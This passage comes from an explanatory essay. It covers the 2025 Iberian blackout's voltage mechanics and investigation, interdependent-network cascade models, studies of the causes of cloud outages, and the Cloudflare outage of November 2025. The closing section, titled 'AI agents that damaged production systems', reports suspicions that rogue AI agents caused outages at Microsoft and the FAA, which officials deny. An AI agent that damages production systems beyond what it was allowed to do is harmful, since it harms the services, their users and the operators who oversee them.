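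The blackout affected 55 million people according to Bialek's *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026), or 60 million according to Pacheco's *Obsolete electricity grid triggered blackout in Portugal and Spain, experts reveal* (2025). *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report on causes in March 2026, but did not assign liability. Specialists from the Austrian and Hungarian grid companies led the panel, but its members included an engineer from the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and three people from Spain's regulator, the CNMC.

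### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage drives current through a grid. Spain's main transmission lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), and operators try to keep the voltage near that value because equipment works badly at low voltage and high voltage can damage it. Protection devices at each power plant disconnect the plant if the voltage rises or falls too far.

The current on these lines alternates, completing 50 cycles a second. Twice in every cycle, a coil of wire stores energy in a magnetic field and gives it back. A capacitor, two conductors separated by an insulator, does the same with an electric field, but takes in energy while the coil is releasing it. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth flow, which does no useful work overall. Engineers say that coils absorb reactive power and capacitors supply it. Bialek explains that absorbing it lowers the voltage and supplying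 it raises the voltage.

A transmission line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. Its capacitance supplies a nearly constant amount, while its inductance absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line carrying a heavy current supplies 60 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) and absorbs 90, so that it absorbs a net 30 Mvar and pulls the voltage down. If the current halves, the inductance absorbs a quarter as much, 22.5 Mvar, and the line supplies a net 37.5 Mvar, which pushes the voltage up. A lightly loaded grid therefore tends towards high voltage, and operators often switch some lines off at night so that the others carry more current.

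Reactive power has to be balanced locally because sending it a long way requires a large voltage difference between the ends of the line. The flow along a line is roughly Vr(Vs − Vr)/X, where Vs and Vr are the voltages at the sending and receiving ends and X is the line's reactance, which grows with its length. With 400 kV at the receiving end and a reactance of 30 ohms, sending 100 Mvar requires a voltage difference of 7.5 kV. On a line four times as long, it requires 30 kV, which is more than most grids can tolerate.

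Operators can absorb surplus reactive power in several ways. The large spinning generators in gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants can adjust their reactive power smoothly and automatically as the voltage changes. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power when operators switch them on. Solar and wind plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can also absorb or supply reactive power if programmed to.

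### Stopping the oscillations

Wind and solar plants, mostly in the south-west, were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity that day. Only ten conventional plants were providing voltage support, fewer than usual, because one plant had a fire and a replacement did not connect in time. Few of the ten were in the south-west, where the voltage later rose most sharply.

At 12:03 the voltage, frequency and power flows in Iberia began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds, and they did so for about five minutes. Investigators traced this oscillation to the controls of one renewable plant, which is not named in the reports. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, of a kind engineers knew well. It had a period of nearly five seconds and lasted about three minutes. The rotors of generators across Europe behave as if connected by springs, and in this oscillation the Iberian rotors swing against those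 in eastern Europe.

Red Eléctrica responded by reconnecting ten transmission lines, reducing exports to France, and switching a direct-current link to France to a fixed-flow mode. It also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the swings. These measures followed a protocol agreed with the French operator, and they worked. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of slides for the press, they "naturally" raised the voltage, although it stayed within the operating range.

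The lines account for much of this increase. Ten extra lines shared the same power, so each line carried less current and absorbed less reactive power. Lower exports also reduced the current on lines across Spain, and fewer reactors were connected to absorb the surplus reactive power. The lightly loaded lines and firm voltage that help damp an oscillation also make an overvoltage harder to prevent.

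Both oscillations had ended before the generators began to disconnect, so they did not directly cause the blackout. Their main effect was to reduce the grid's margin. Operators did reconnect some reactors afterwards, which ENTSO-E reports helped steady the voltage until 12:32.

### Ninety seconds

The table combines times and quantities from Bialek and ENTSO-E. A megawatt (MW) measures ordinary power, the kind that does useful work.

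| Time on 28 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, smaller ones producing 208 MW disconnect, and demand from local grids rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants producing 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants producing 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
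| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to lose step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The three large losses from 12:32:57 onwards totalled 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds. Some of the apparent increase in demand in the first minute was lost generation. When a rooftop solar panel disconnects, the house draws power from the grid instead, and a grid operator sees only an increase in demand.

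Each loss raised the voltage in two ways. Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. A plant that produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 Mvar will absorb only 10 Mvar if its output falls to 50 MW, and none if it disconnects. The lines that had carried the plant's power also carried less current and therefore absorbed less reactive power. The higher voltage then reached other plants, whose protection disconnected them.

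Load shedding, which disconnects customers to balance supply and demand, made the overvoltage worse. It starts automatically when frequency falls, and it normally rescues a grid that has lost too many generators. But the customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, and without them the lines carried even less current. According to Bialek, though, the investigators found that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. The direct-current link, in its fixed mode, kept exporting power to France until the end, although Iberia was running short.

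European incident rules count high voltage as a violation only once it has lasted 30 seconds. According to an extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spain's high voltage did not last long enough to count, and the earlier oscillations broke none of the criteria. The rules suit slow changes in voltage that an operator can correct.

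The disconnection of the lines to France protected the rest of Europe, but Portugal had no such protection. Its wind and solar plants above 1 MW help to control voltage, and it had lost no generation before 12:33:18, but its grid was so closely connected to Spain's that it collapsed too. The Portuguese grid was fully restored in 12 hours and the Spanish grid in 16. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), the connections to neighbouring countries were crucial to the recovery.

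### Why nothing absorbed the surplus

Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, and deciding to do so and switching them on took longer than the time left before the blackout. Power Magazine notes that operators had disconnected some of these unused reactors only minutes earlier, during the oscillations. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly.

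The renewable plants could not help control the voltage because their rules tied reactive power to output. In Leveson's terms, each plant acted on the voltage without any feedback about it. A plant that reduced its output for an unrelated reason would raise the voltage nearby and would not correct it.

Some conventional plants, which did receive that feedback, absorbed less than the operator had asked for. The Spanish rule required a plant to match its reactive power target at least 75% of the time, but it did not specify how fast a plant must react and set no financial penalty. The panel found that some plants had not met even this requirement, though it said they might have had exemptions. A plant could also meet the requirement over a month without contributing during the critical 90 seconds.

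Spain's wide voltage range reduced the margin further. Its rules allowed up to 435 kV on the main grid, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. A plant must stay connected within the permitted range but may disconnect above it to protect itself. The Olive Press (2026) reports that the panel found a very small gap, or none, between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage that triggers disconnection. With a limit of 420 kV and protection set at 435 kV, operators would have had a 15 kV margin in which to notice a problem.

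Many protection devices did not follow even the Spanish limits. Bialek says that plants were disconnecting while the transmission voltage was still below 435 kV. Some owners had set the devices to act too early, and others had designed the small networks behind their connection points so poorly that the voltage there differed from that on the main grid. A device on such a network can respond correctly to the local voltage and still disconnect a solar farm when the grid needs it.

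The evidence about individual plants is incomplete. Modern Power Systems reports a reading of 435.4 kV when one of two substations lost its generators, but the loss may already have raised the voltage. The factual report gave no reason for the disconnections at either substation, although Bialek says overvoltage caused them. The panel never established what caused most of the 928 MW loss a second later. pv magazine attributes such gaps to missing fault records. An independent engineer quoted by Science Media Centre Spain considers the report technically sound but not definitive in every detail.

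### The operator, the generators and the government

In its June 2025 report, Red Eléctrica (2025) said that it had scheduled enough conventional plants to control the voltage. It also rejected the popular explanation that the grid had too little inertia, saying that Spain had more inertia than ENTSO-E recommends. Inertia is the resistance of heavy spinning generators to a change in frequency, and solar plants provide little of it. The panel's findings support Red Eléctrica on this point. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the final report as finding that Iberia would have lost synchronism with the European grid even with much higher inertia.

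Red Eléctrica also recommended a voltage control service that would require plants to fulfil their obligations, which implies that some had not. According to Balkan Green Energy News, a Spanish government committee criticised both sides, finding that voltage control had been insufficient and that some plants had disconnected before the voltage passed the permitted limits. Solar industry associations replied that their plants could already control voltage but that the regulations did not let them.

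Others blame the operator's planning. Strategic Energy quotes an engineer, Jorge Antonio González Sánchez, who says that the voltage had swung for days before the blackout and began swinging again at 9:30 that morning, and that Red Eléctrica failed to anticipate or correct the problem. He also questions Red Eléctrica's decision to reconnect lines and its handling of the link with France. The panel dates the first significant voltage variations that day to 10:30.

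The operator and the generators can both be partly right. Ten plants might have been enough if all of them had delivered what Red Eléctrica asked for. But Red Eléctrica was responsible for choosing the plants, and it knew that voltage control works only locally, so the plants' locations mattered as well as their number. Determining whether an eleventh plant would have been enough requires a simulation, and missing records make any such simulation uncertain.

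In April 2026 the CNMC opened an investigation into Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law, and five into each of the big generating companies for alleged "serious" ones. Bialek did not yet know the results when he wrote in August. He attributes the deeper responsibility to national policy, which focused on building renewable plants and neglected the controls that a grid with many of them needs.

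The blackout involved both component faults and interactions. The protection devices that were set too low were faulty. On most readings, so were the conventional plants that missed their targets and the renewable plant that started the first oscillation. The other renewable plants followed their rules on reactive power, load shedding worked as designed, and the measures taken to damp the oscillations succeeded. Correct protection settings alone might have stopped the cascade, or might only have delayed it, because Spain's voltage would still have been rising with little to absorb the surplus reactive power.

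### Two networks that need each other

The blackout disrupted metro services, and mobile phone service failed across much of both countries over the following hours as the batteries at radio masts ran down. Phone networks depend on the grid, and the grid also depends on communications if engineers need them to restart power stations. The panel's recommendations on restoring power do cover communication.

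Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues built a mathematical model of such two-way dependencies in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which *Nature* published in 2010. The usual example of the model is the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003, which the researchers attribute to the coupling between power stations and the computers that controlled them.

The model has two networks, each a set of nodes connected by links. Every node has one partner in the other network and stops working if its partner does. A node also stops working if it loses its connection to the largest cluster of working nodes in its own network. When some nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second fail too. This cuts other nodes in the second network off from its largest cluster, and their partners in the first network then fail. The process repeats until no more nodes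 fail.

The result is easiest to derive by starting with one network. Suppose links connect its nodes at random, with an average of k links per node, and a share p of the nodes remains after the first failures. Let P be the share of all the original nodes that ends up in the main cluster. A node belongs to the cluster if it survived the first failures and at least one of its neighbours belongs too. In a large random network, the number of neighbours in the cluster follows a Poisson distribution with mean kP, so the probability of having none is exp(−kP). This gives

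P = p(1 − exp(−kP)).

With two networks, a node needs a neighbour in the surviving cluster, and so does its partner. The networks are wired independently, so the two probabilities multiply:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))².

The p is not squared because a node and its partner survive the first failures together or not at all.

To find where the system collapses, we can write x for kP and rearrange the equation to kp = x/(1 − exp(−x))². The right-hand side is very large when x is close to zero and when x is large, so it has a minimum in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(x) = 1 + 2x, so the minimum is 2.4554, at x ≈ 1.2564. If kp is smaller than 2.4554, the original equation's only solution is P = 0. At p = 2.4554/k the surviving share is still 1.2564/k, and just below that point it is zero.

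For one network the rearranged equation is kp = x/(1 − exp(−x)). Its right-hand side falls steadily towards 1 as x approaches zero, with no dip. The main cluster therefore shrinks gradually and disappears at p = 1/k.

The following values come from solving both equations for an average of four links per node.

| Share of nodes left after the first failures | Main cluster, one network | Main cluster, two linked networks |
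|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0 |
| 30% | 9% | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

At 90% the dependency hardly matters. Between 62% and 61%, the loss of one more node in a hundred destroys everything that was left.

The collapse can also develop slowly. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) describes simulations with 128,000 nodes just below the threshold. The main cluster held nearly steady through many rounds of failure, then suddenly dropped to nothing.

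A single network with a few very well-connected hubs usually withstands random failures better than one in which all nodes have similar numbers of links. In the linked model, networks with hubs are instead more fragile, because a hub in one network may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links of its own.

Backup power weakens the dependency between networks. Havlin and colleagues treat a server with its own emergency supply as a node without a partner. When 80% of nodes have partners, the collapse is still abrupt, but at 10% the loss is gradual, as in a single network. This suggests that an owner need not protect every node, but must protect enough of them to make the loss gradual.

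### Testing the model on power grids

The Italian example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the well-known map of failures spreading between power stations and servers shows a simulation, not what happened in Italy. Havlin and colleagues describe the map as a cartoon of a typical cascade. The researchers took the real positions of the stations and servers, assumed that each server drew power from the nearest station, and ran the model.

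The formula also gives an absurd answer for an ordinary grid. A widely used model of the Polish grid has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, or about 2.42 links per node. Since 2.4554 ÷ 2.42 is slightly more than 1, the formula predicts that two linked networks of this density would collapse even if no node had failed. Real grids are not random networks, and a communication network that follows the same roads and valleys as the grid is not independent of it. The thresholds of 0.61 and 0.25 for four links per node are therefore exact for an abstract system, but they don't show how many substations a country can lose.

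A more basic objection is that models based only on connections leave out how current shifts when a line fails. The current moves to other paths according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. To measure how much this omission matters, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and a standard test grid. They compared a measure based on connections with the size of the blackout in a model that included power flows.

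The correlation was 0.477 across all simulations and only 0.210 for random failures. Many disturbances that left more than 90% of the connections between customers and generators intact still produced very large blackouts. Removing ten nodes at random blacked out 20% of demand on average, but removing the ten that carried the most power blacked out 72%. Hines and colleagues studied single grids and did not test the linked model, but that model also assumes that a node works as long as it is connected.

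In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) tested the linked model. They simulated the Polish grid joined to a communication network, disabled 5% of the nodes at random, and varied the share of grid nodes with a communication partner. When a line became overloaded, a control centre could detect it through the communication network and order the best available reductions in supply or demand.

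The effect of adding links depended on what happened when one side failed. More links meant smaller blackouts when communication nodes had reliable batteries, and also when a communication node could fail because its local area lost power. More links did harm only when losing a communication node immediately shut down the generators and customers at its partner. Korkali and colleagues regard that design as unrealistic, because the industry tries to keep failures in one network from causing failures in the other. In Buldyrev's model, having no links is always best, since a link there can carry failures but not instructions.

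*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) models two networks that can pass excess load to each other, and its result falls between those of the other two models. Adding a few connections cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70%, but adding too many increased it again. The three models disagree mostly because they represent different kinds of link, and a real grid has all of them. In 2025, the blackout spread from Spain to Portugal through the lines between them, and Spain's lines to its neighbours later helped it restart.

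### What the models miss about Iberia

The speed of the Iberian grid's collapse is not evidence that a second network was involved. Buldyrev's model predicts sudden collapse in linked networks, but a feedback loop within a single grid can also cause one. The panel's list of causes does not include a loss of communications, and the plants that disconnected were still connected to the main cluster of an intact network when their own protection devices removed them. The model fits the loss of mobile service better, since masts do need the grid, but it counts rounds of failure rather than hours. It cannot represent the several hours a mast runs on a battery, during which engineers can work to restore its supply.

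The more realistic models cannot reproduce the blackout either, because Hines and Korkali both used a simplified power-flow calculation that treats the voltage as constant everywhere. In their simulations the danger is overloaded lines, so reducing the flow makes the grid safer. On 28 April the danger in Spain came from lines that carried too little current. Korkali's control centre can disconnect customers to relieve an overload, but in Spain disconnecting them raised the voltage.

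Korkali's finding that control links reduce cascades therefore depends on the controllers having a correct process model. Spain's automatic load shedding treated a falling frequency as a simple shortage of generation and disconnected load. Still, the comparison with Portugal favours the broader conclusion that such links help. Portuguese renewable plants responded to voltage, unlike Spanish ones. Giving Spanish plants the same response, or making reactors automatic, would have added links between measurement and action, making the grid more interconnected and probably safer.

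Engineers had also paid more attention to low voltage than to high voltage. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that ENTSO-E had also attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage, so the problem is not confined to grids with Spain's unusual rules. The Iberian panel's 22 recommendations include a common voltage range of 380 to 420 kV and active voltage control by renewable plants.

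Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to do this in October 2025. The change gives Spain many fast controllers where they are most needed, but they will all act on the same grid. The first oscillation on 28 April came from the controls of a single plant, and Bialek warns that engineers understand individual inverters well but not how thousands behave when connected together.

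## How often interactions cause outages

Investigators write long reports mainly about complicated failures, so the outages described so far are not a fair test of the common claim that large systems fail because of interactions rather than single component failures. A fair test needs many outages, including routine ones, and a rule for deciding which count as interaction failures. Researchers have collected hundreds of outages, but each group used a different rule and had to rely on what companies chose to explain.

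### Six hundred outages from the news

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular internet services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's cloud. The researchers searched the web for outages of each service in every month from 2009 to 2015, read the first 30 results of each search, and collected 1,247 news stories and company reports about these outages. At least four researchers reviewed each outage and tagged it with one or more of 13 causes.

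No source gave a cause for 355 of the outages. The other 242 received 340 tags, and the table shows the six most common. Gunawi and colleagues published percentages of the 340 tags. The last two columns give the same counts as percentages of outages.

| Cause | Outages with this tag | Share of all tags | Share of outages with a known cause | Share of all outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 54 | 16% | 22% | 9% |
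| Network | 52 | 15% | 21% | 9% |
| Software bug | 51 | 15% | 21% | 9% |
| Configuration | 34 | 10% | 14% | 6% |
| Traffic load | 31 | 9% | 13% | 5% |
| Failure of another service | 28 | 8% | 12% | 5% |

These columns are easy to confuse. *Does The Cloud Need Stabilizing?* (Demirbas, Charapko and Ailijiang, 2018) states that only 15% of the 597 failures resulted from bugs, but 15% is the share of tags. The true share of failures caused by bugs could be well above any of the three percentages, because Gunawi and colleagues used the tag only when a report explicitly mentioned a bug or software error.

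None of the 13 tags is specifically for interactions. The closest is the failure of another service, but interactions also appear under other tags. In 2010 Facebook made a correct change to a server setting, but every client program treated it as invalid and sent new queries, which overwhelmed the databases. Gunawi and colleagues discuss this case under configuration and load. They also found that many failed upgrades involved new software that had passed its own tests but then caused problems in other programs.

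Even outages tagged as equipment failures often involve an interaction. Network, power, storage, server and other hardware failures make up 102 of the 340 tags, although these services have spare equipment for such failures. Gunawi and colleagues explain that a spare helps only if the system detects the failure, the failover code works, and the spare itself runs. They found examples of each step failing. In one outage, a controller failed to synchronise the backup generators after a power failure. In another, the primary and secondary network devices had the same memory error.

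The tags give less support to Cook's view that a catastrophe needs several failures at once. Each of the 242 explained outages has at least one tag, and there are 98 additional tags, so at least 144 outages (about 60%) have only one recorded cause. But the tags record only what companies published, and a company that blamed "a network problem" may have left out that a backup also failed to start.

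### Failures between working programs

Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, used a much stricter definition. They counted a failure only if it arose between two independently maintained systems and neither was buggy by its own specification. They excluded cases in which one service broke down and disrupted others that depended on it. That rule alone would exclude the many services that failed along with Amazon's DynamoDB in 2025. They also excluded failures caused by programs competing for the same hardware.

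The study covered 20 recent public incident reports from Google, 20 from Microsoft, and all 15 detailed summaries that Amazon had published. Of these 55 incidents, 11 (20%) met the definition. The reports are not a random sample, but if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 12% to 32%. The 11 incidents lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, and eight of them also disrupted other services.

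One outage began when Google retired a monitor that kept reporting that a system for identifying users was using zero resources. A program that sets quotas took the zero as the expected load and cut the system's quota. The system then failed, and YouTube and Gmail failed with it. Both programs accepted zero as a valid value, but they interpreted it differently.

Most of the reports contained too little detail to show what had gone wrong in the code, so Tang and colleagues collected a second sample of 120 failures of the same kind from the public issue databases of seven open-source systems for storing and processing data. Of these, 61 (51%) arose when one system read or wrote another's data, 39 (32%) arose in management (configuration and monitoring), and 20 (17%) arose in control tasks such as scheduling and allocating resources.

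The data failures were often mundane. For example, the data-processing program Spark required file sizes to be zero or more, but the storage system HDFS reported −1 for compressed files. In one control failure, the program Flink requested computing capacity from a resource manager every half-second, and its design relied on each request finishing before the next. When the manager took longer, Flink repeated the outstanding requests and added new ones, until thousands had piled up.

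The 51–32–17 split describes failures in open-source software, not the 11 cloud incidents, and it depends heavily on the sample. When Tang and colleagues applied their definition to an older collection of bugs, from 2011 to 2014, 69% of the 39 failures they found were in the control category. The 120 cases also don't show how common such failures are. The researchers drew their sample of 360 issues from those that named at least two of the systems, so the one-third share can't be extended to all failures.

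Tang and colleagues' boundary is also less sharp than their definition suggests. In one of the 120 cases, Hive, a program for querying data, ignored every update to another program's configuration. They themselves attribute this to a bug in Hive that left a flag unset.

*Cross-System Interaction Failures* (Xu and Sun, 2024) argues that individual cloud programs are becoming smaller and simpler while their interactions grow more complex. If so, the share of failures caused by interactions should be rising, but 11 incidents are too few to show a trend.

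### Newer collections

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) collects failure reports from companies' status pages and from websites where users complain about outages. In one year of reports from Microsoft's and Google's clouds, configuration errors were the most common cause, followed by overload and network problems. Configuration errors led by a wide margin among outages that affected more than one region.

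Configuration errors are the leading cause of multi-region outages, which suggests that these outages involve more than a component fault. A bad setting can reach every region in minutes if no safeguard stops it, while a broken disk affects only one building. The archive has no category for missing safeguards.

Companies' internal records avoid some of the problems of public reports. Besides Amazon's major outages, Yang and colleagues examined more than 1,000 incidents at Huawei Cloud in 2019 and found that improper service dependency was the most common reason for failure. But they give no percentage, and they had an interest in the result because they were introducing a tool for measuring dependencies.

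The newest survey, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), covers about 1,800 studies and describes 11 that examined real failures. Those 11 identify complex dependencies, faulty automation, slow diagnosis and accumulated design shortcuts as problems. One reproduced 22 industrial faults, another surveyed 106 practitioners, and a third analysed 210 bugs in programs that manage other software. These units are too different to average, and the survey warns against comparing the results of its core studies.

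### What companies choose to publish

Talluri and colleagues left Amazon, the largest cloud provider, out of their analysis of causes because it stated a cause for only 2.1% of the events they collected. Microsoft and Google gave no cause for 46% of their outages in the study. According to Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019), providers usually said little or nothing about outages and sometimes did not admit to them.

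Companies that publish more about their outages appear to have more of them. In Gunawi's sample, one social network had an average of 23 recorded outages a year, mostly because it issued press releases about them, while about half of the 32 services averaged fewer than three. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 incident reports, of which 429 come from the software company Atlassian and none from Amazon, so any statistic computed from all 950 would largely describe Atlassian's failures.

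Cetin (2023), in *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures*, compared status pages with complaints on the website Down Detector for 2018 to 2020. Google's page listed 442 failures, more than Amazon's or Microsoft's, but the complaints indicated only 42 failures at Google, against 452 at Amazon and 314 at Microsoft. Part of the gap arises because the complaint data for Google began ten months late and because a status page lists each affected service separately. But in October 2019, Amazon had its second-highest monthly average of complaints while its status page recorded no outage.

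The effect of this bias on the share of interaction failures is hard to predict. A failure that spreads to other companies' services makes the news, and providers tend to write long reports only about the worst incidents, so public samples probably contain too many cascades. But a short notice that gives the cause as "a configuration issue" can leave out an interaction that a fuller report would have described. The Huawei result suggests that publicity alone doesn't explain why dependencies rank so high.

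### Why the shares do not add up

Tang's 20% and the 38% of Amazon outages that Yang and colleagues linked to dependencies can't be added to get the share of outages caused by interactions, because the percentages have different denominators and the samples may overlap. Both samples include incident summaries that Amazon published, and an incident could qualify for both groups if two programs disagreed about a value and the failure then spread through a dependency.

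Tags within one study can also overlap. Microsoft's Azure cloud failed in 2014 after an operator wrongly switched on a new setting across the whole infrastructure during an upgrade, which exposed a bug in the storage servers. Gunawi and colleagues tagged this outage as upgrade, configuration, human error and bug, so adding up the shares for each tag would count it four times.

Some classifications also mix the origin of a failure with the way it spread. The categories in *CloudIR-Bench* include both configuration errors and cascading failures, and the Rogers outage of 2022 was both. One event can also appear in a collection several times. When a cloud provider fails, each customer's service has its own outage, recorded with the cause "failure of another service".

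### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, which has an unusually full public explanation, shows how much the choice of category matters. Cloudflare passes visitors' requests to its customers' websites and filters out attacks on the way. Much of this traffic failed for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) calls it the company's worst outage since 2019.

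Part of Cloudflare's software scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model uses about 60 features, which are traits of a request. Every five minutes, a program writes a list of these features to a file and sends it to every machine on the network. To make the list, the program queries a database for the columns of one table. The database described these columns in two places, but the program's account had access to only one of them, so the query worked without specifying which to use.

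At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions so that accounts could see both, because they wanted more precise control over what each user's queries could do. The unchanged query now returned duplicate rows, which made the file longer. The proxy, the program that handles web requests, had reserved memory for at most 200 features. When it loaded the longer file, the limit check returned an error that the surrounding code did not handle, and the proxy crashed.

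Cloudflare's figures are not quite consistent. The company says the file doubled in size, but the list must have more than tripled to grow from 60 to over 200.

The database was being updated in stages, and at first only some of its machines produced the bad file. The network therefore recovered and failed again every few minutes, which led engineers to suspect an attack. They stopped the file's distribution at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30. A backlog of login attempts and retries then overloaded the customer dashboard for about an hour.

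On one reading, the proxy was simply a faulty program. Vonng, a blogger who urges companies to leave the cloud, complains of "no defensive programming, no graceful degradation". The developers had set the limit of 200 themselves, and a test with 201 features would have revealed the crash. A better proxy would have rejected the file, kept the previous one and raised an alarm. It would have kept running after an oversized file from any source, much as a limit at the FAA's older routers would have protected them from any flood.

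On the other reading, the outage began with the duplicates. The database returned accurate information, the permission change worked as intended, and the limit was more than three times what the model needed. The query had worked while its account could see only one set of columns. Cloudflare says people had made an assumption about what such a query would return. The permission change made that assumption false, and nobody had recorded that the length of a file on every machine depended on it.

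Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time, and both received the bad file. The new proxy crashed, while the old one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked many real visitors. Preventing the crash would not have been enough if the new proxy had kept working with bad data. A limit on length would have accepted a list that had doubled to 120 entries, even though half of them were duplicates.

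The errors that most visitors saw required both a component defect, which caused the crash, and an interaction, which produced the duplicates. Cloudflare promised to address both by checking the configuration files it generates as strictly as data from users, which protects the boundary between programs, and by reviewing how every module of the proxy handles errors.

Gunawi would probably tag the outage "upgrade" or "configuration", and add "software bug" if an unhandled error counts as a software error. In Talluri's classification, it could fall under configuration, code, or side effects of maintenance. Tang and colleagues might count it because of the mismatch between the database and the query, or exclude it because of the defect in the proxy. For a customer whose website went down, the cause was the failure of another service.

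### Redescribing an interaction as a defect

A sceptic can argue that interaction failures are not a distinct kind of failure, because any of them can be reclassified as an ordinary defect. If a component could have prevented the failure by behaving differently, adding that behaviour to its specification makes the component defective. At Cloudflare, the added requirement could be for the query to name one set of columns, for the proxy to survive any file, or for a permission change to leave the results of existing queries alone. Each requirement sounds reasonable after the event, and each makes a different component faulty.

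The objection also affects the statistics. Suppose Google had a written rule that the quota program must ignore readings from monitors no longer in service. The program would then have been buggy, and Tang and colleagues would have counted 10 incidents instead of 11, even though every machine had done the same thing. Their 20% figure therefore depends partly on how much the companies had written down.

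The objection is logically correct, which is why Mars Polar Lander's software can be called either faulty or sound. Any count of interaction failures depends on how people wrote the specifications.

The two descriptions lead engineers to different tests. Engineers can check whether a program copes with losing a service it needs by switching the service off, but that won't reveal that two running programs interpret −1 differently. To discover that, they have to run both programs together and pass unusual values between them, which developers seldom do. Tang and colleagues found that only 6% of the integration tests for Spark involved another of the systems it works with, and each of those tests used one particular version. They built a tool that ran Spark and Hive together. Although both programs were mature and had many tests of their own, the tool exposed 15 new discrepancies, nine of which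 the programs' developers had acknowledged when the paper appeared.

The repairs differ as well. In 42% of the open-source cases, developers added a check or error handling, and Tang and colleagues say that common fixes left the error-prone interaction unchanged. For Flink and the resource manager, a longer interval between requests would work only until the manager slowed further. A lasting repair requires the two teams to agree on how both programs determine whether a request is still pending.

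Adding a rule to a specification is also much easier after a failure than before it. To write the rule about deregistered monitors in advance, someone at Google would have had to ask what the quota program does with a zero from an out-of-service monitor, which would already be analysing an interaction, whatever the rule was called.

The label still isn't objective, but this suggests a practical way to assign it. A fault is a component defect if developers could have exposed it by testing their component alone, against the documents they had at the time. Hive's missing flag and the crash of Cloudflare's proxy are both component defects. Cloudflare's query is not, because it returned the right rows in every test until someone changed the database permissions.

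### How much of the claim survives

A share of outages is weak evidence of how often components fail. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) points out that designers build large computing systems to tolerate failed components, though faults can still spread from one component to another and sustain themselves. When the protection works, there is no outage, so a collection like Gunawi's doesn't include the failure.

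Suppose a service has 1,000 component failures a year and its spares absorb 99% of them, leaving 10 outages. It also has 15 interaction failures, which the spares cannot absorb. Interactions then cause 15 of 25 outages, or 60%, although they are only 1.5% of all failures. If the spares absorbed 97% of component failures instead, those failures would cause 30 outages, and the share caused by interactions would fall to a third even though their number stayed the same. Reliable parts still matter when interactions cause most outages, because more component failures would lead to more outages.

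The phrase "rather than single component failures" is therefore too strong in one respect. No study here shows that most outages happen while every component is working correctly. Tang's 20% is the only estimate for failures in which neither system had a bug, and it comes from 11 incidents in a biased sample. Every large outage examined in the earlier sections included at least one component fault, such as the FAA's damaged fibre or Spain's badly set protection devices.

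The evidence better supports the word "single". In a service with working spares, one broken part rarely causes an outage unless the detection, the failover or the spare also fails. If interactions are defined more loosely to include dependencies, they were involved in five of Amazon's 13 major outages and were the leading reason for failure at Huawei. "As well as" would fit these results better than "rather than". All of the results come from online services, and the proportions could be quite different in a power grid or an air traffic network.

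## AI agents that damaged production systems

Some people suspected that rogue AI agents caused the outages at Microsoft and the FAA in November 2026. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Microsoft said on 13 November that its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" (ABP Live, *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage*, 2026). FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the air traffic failure (ANI, *Don't believe so*), and he repeated the point three days later (Cyprus Mail, *Root cause of US aviation shutdown not yet determined, Duffy says*, 2026).

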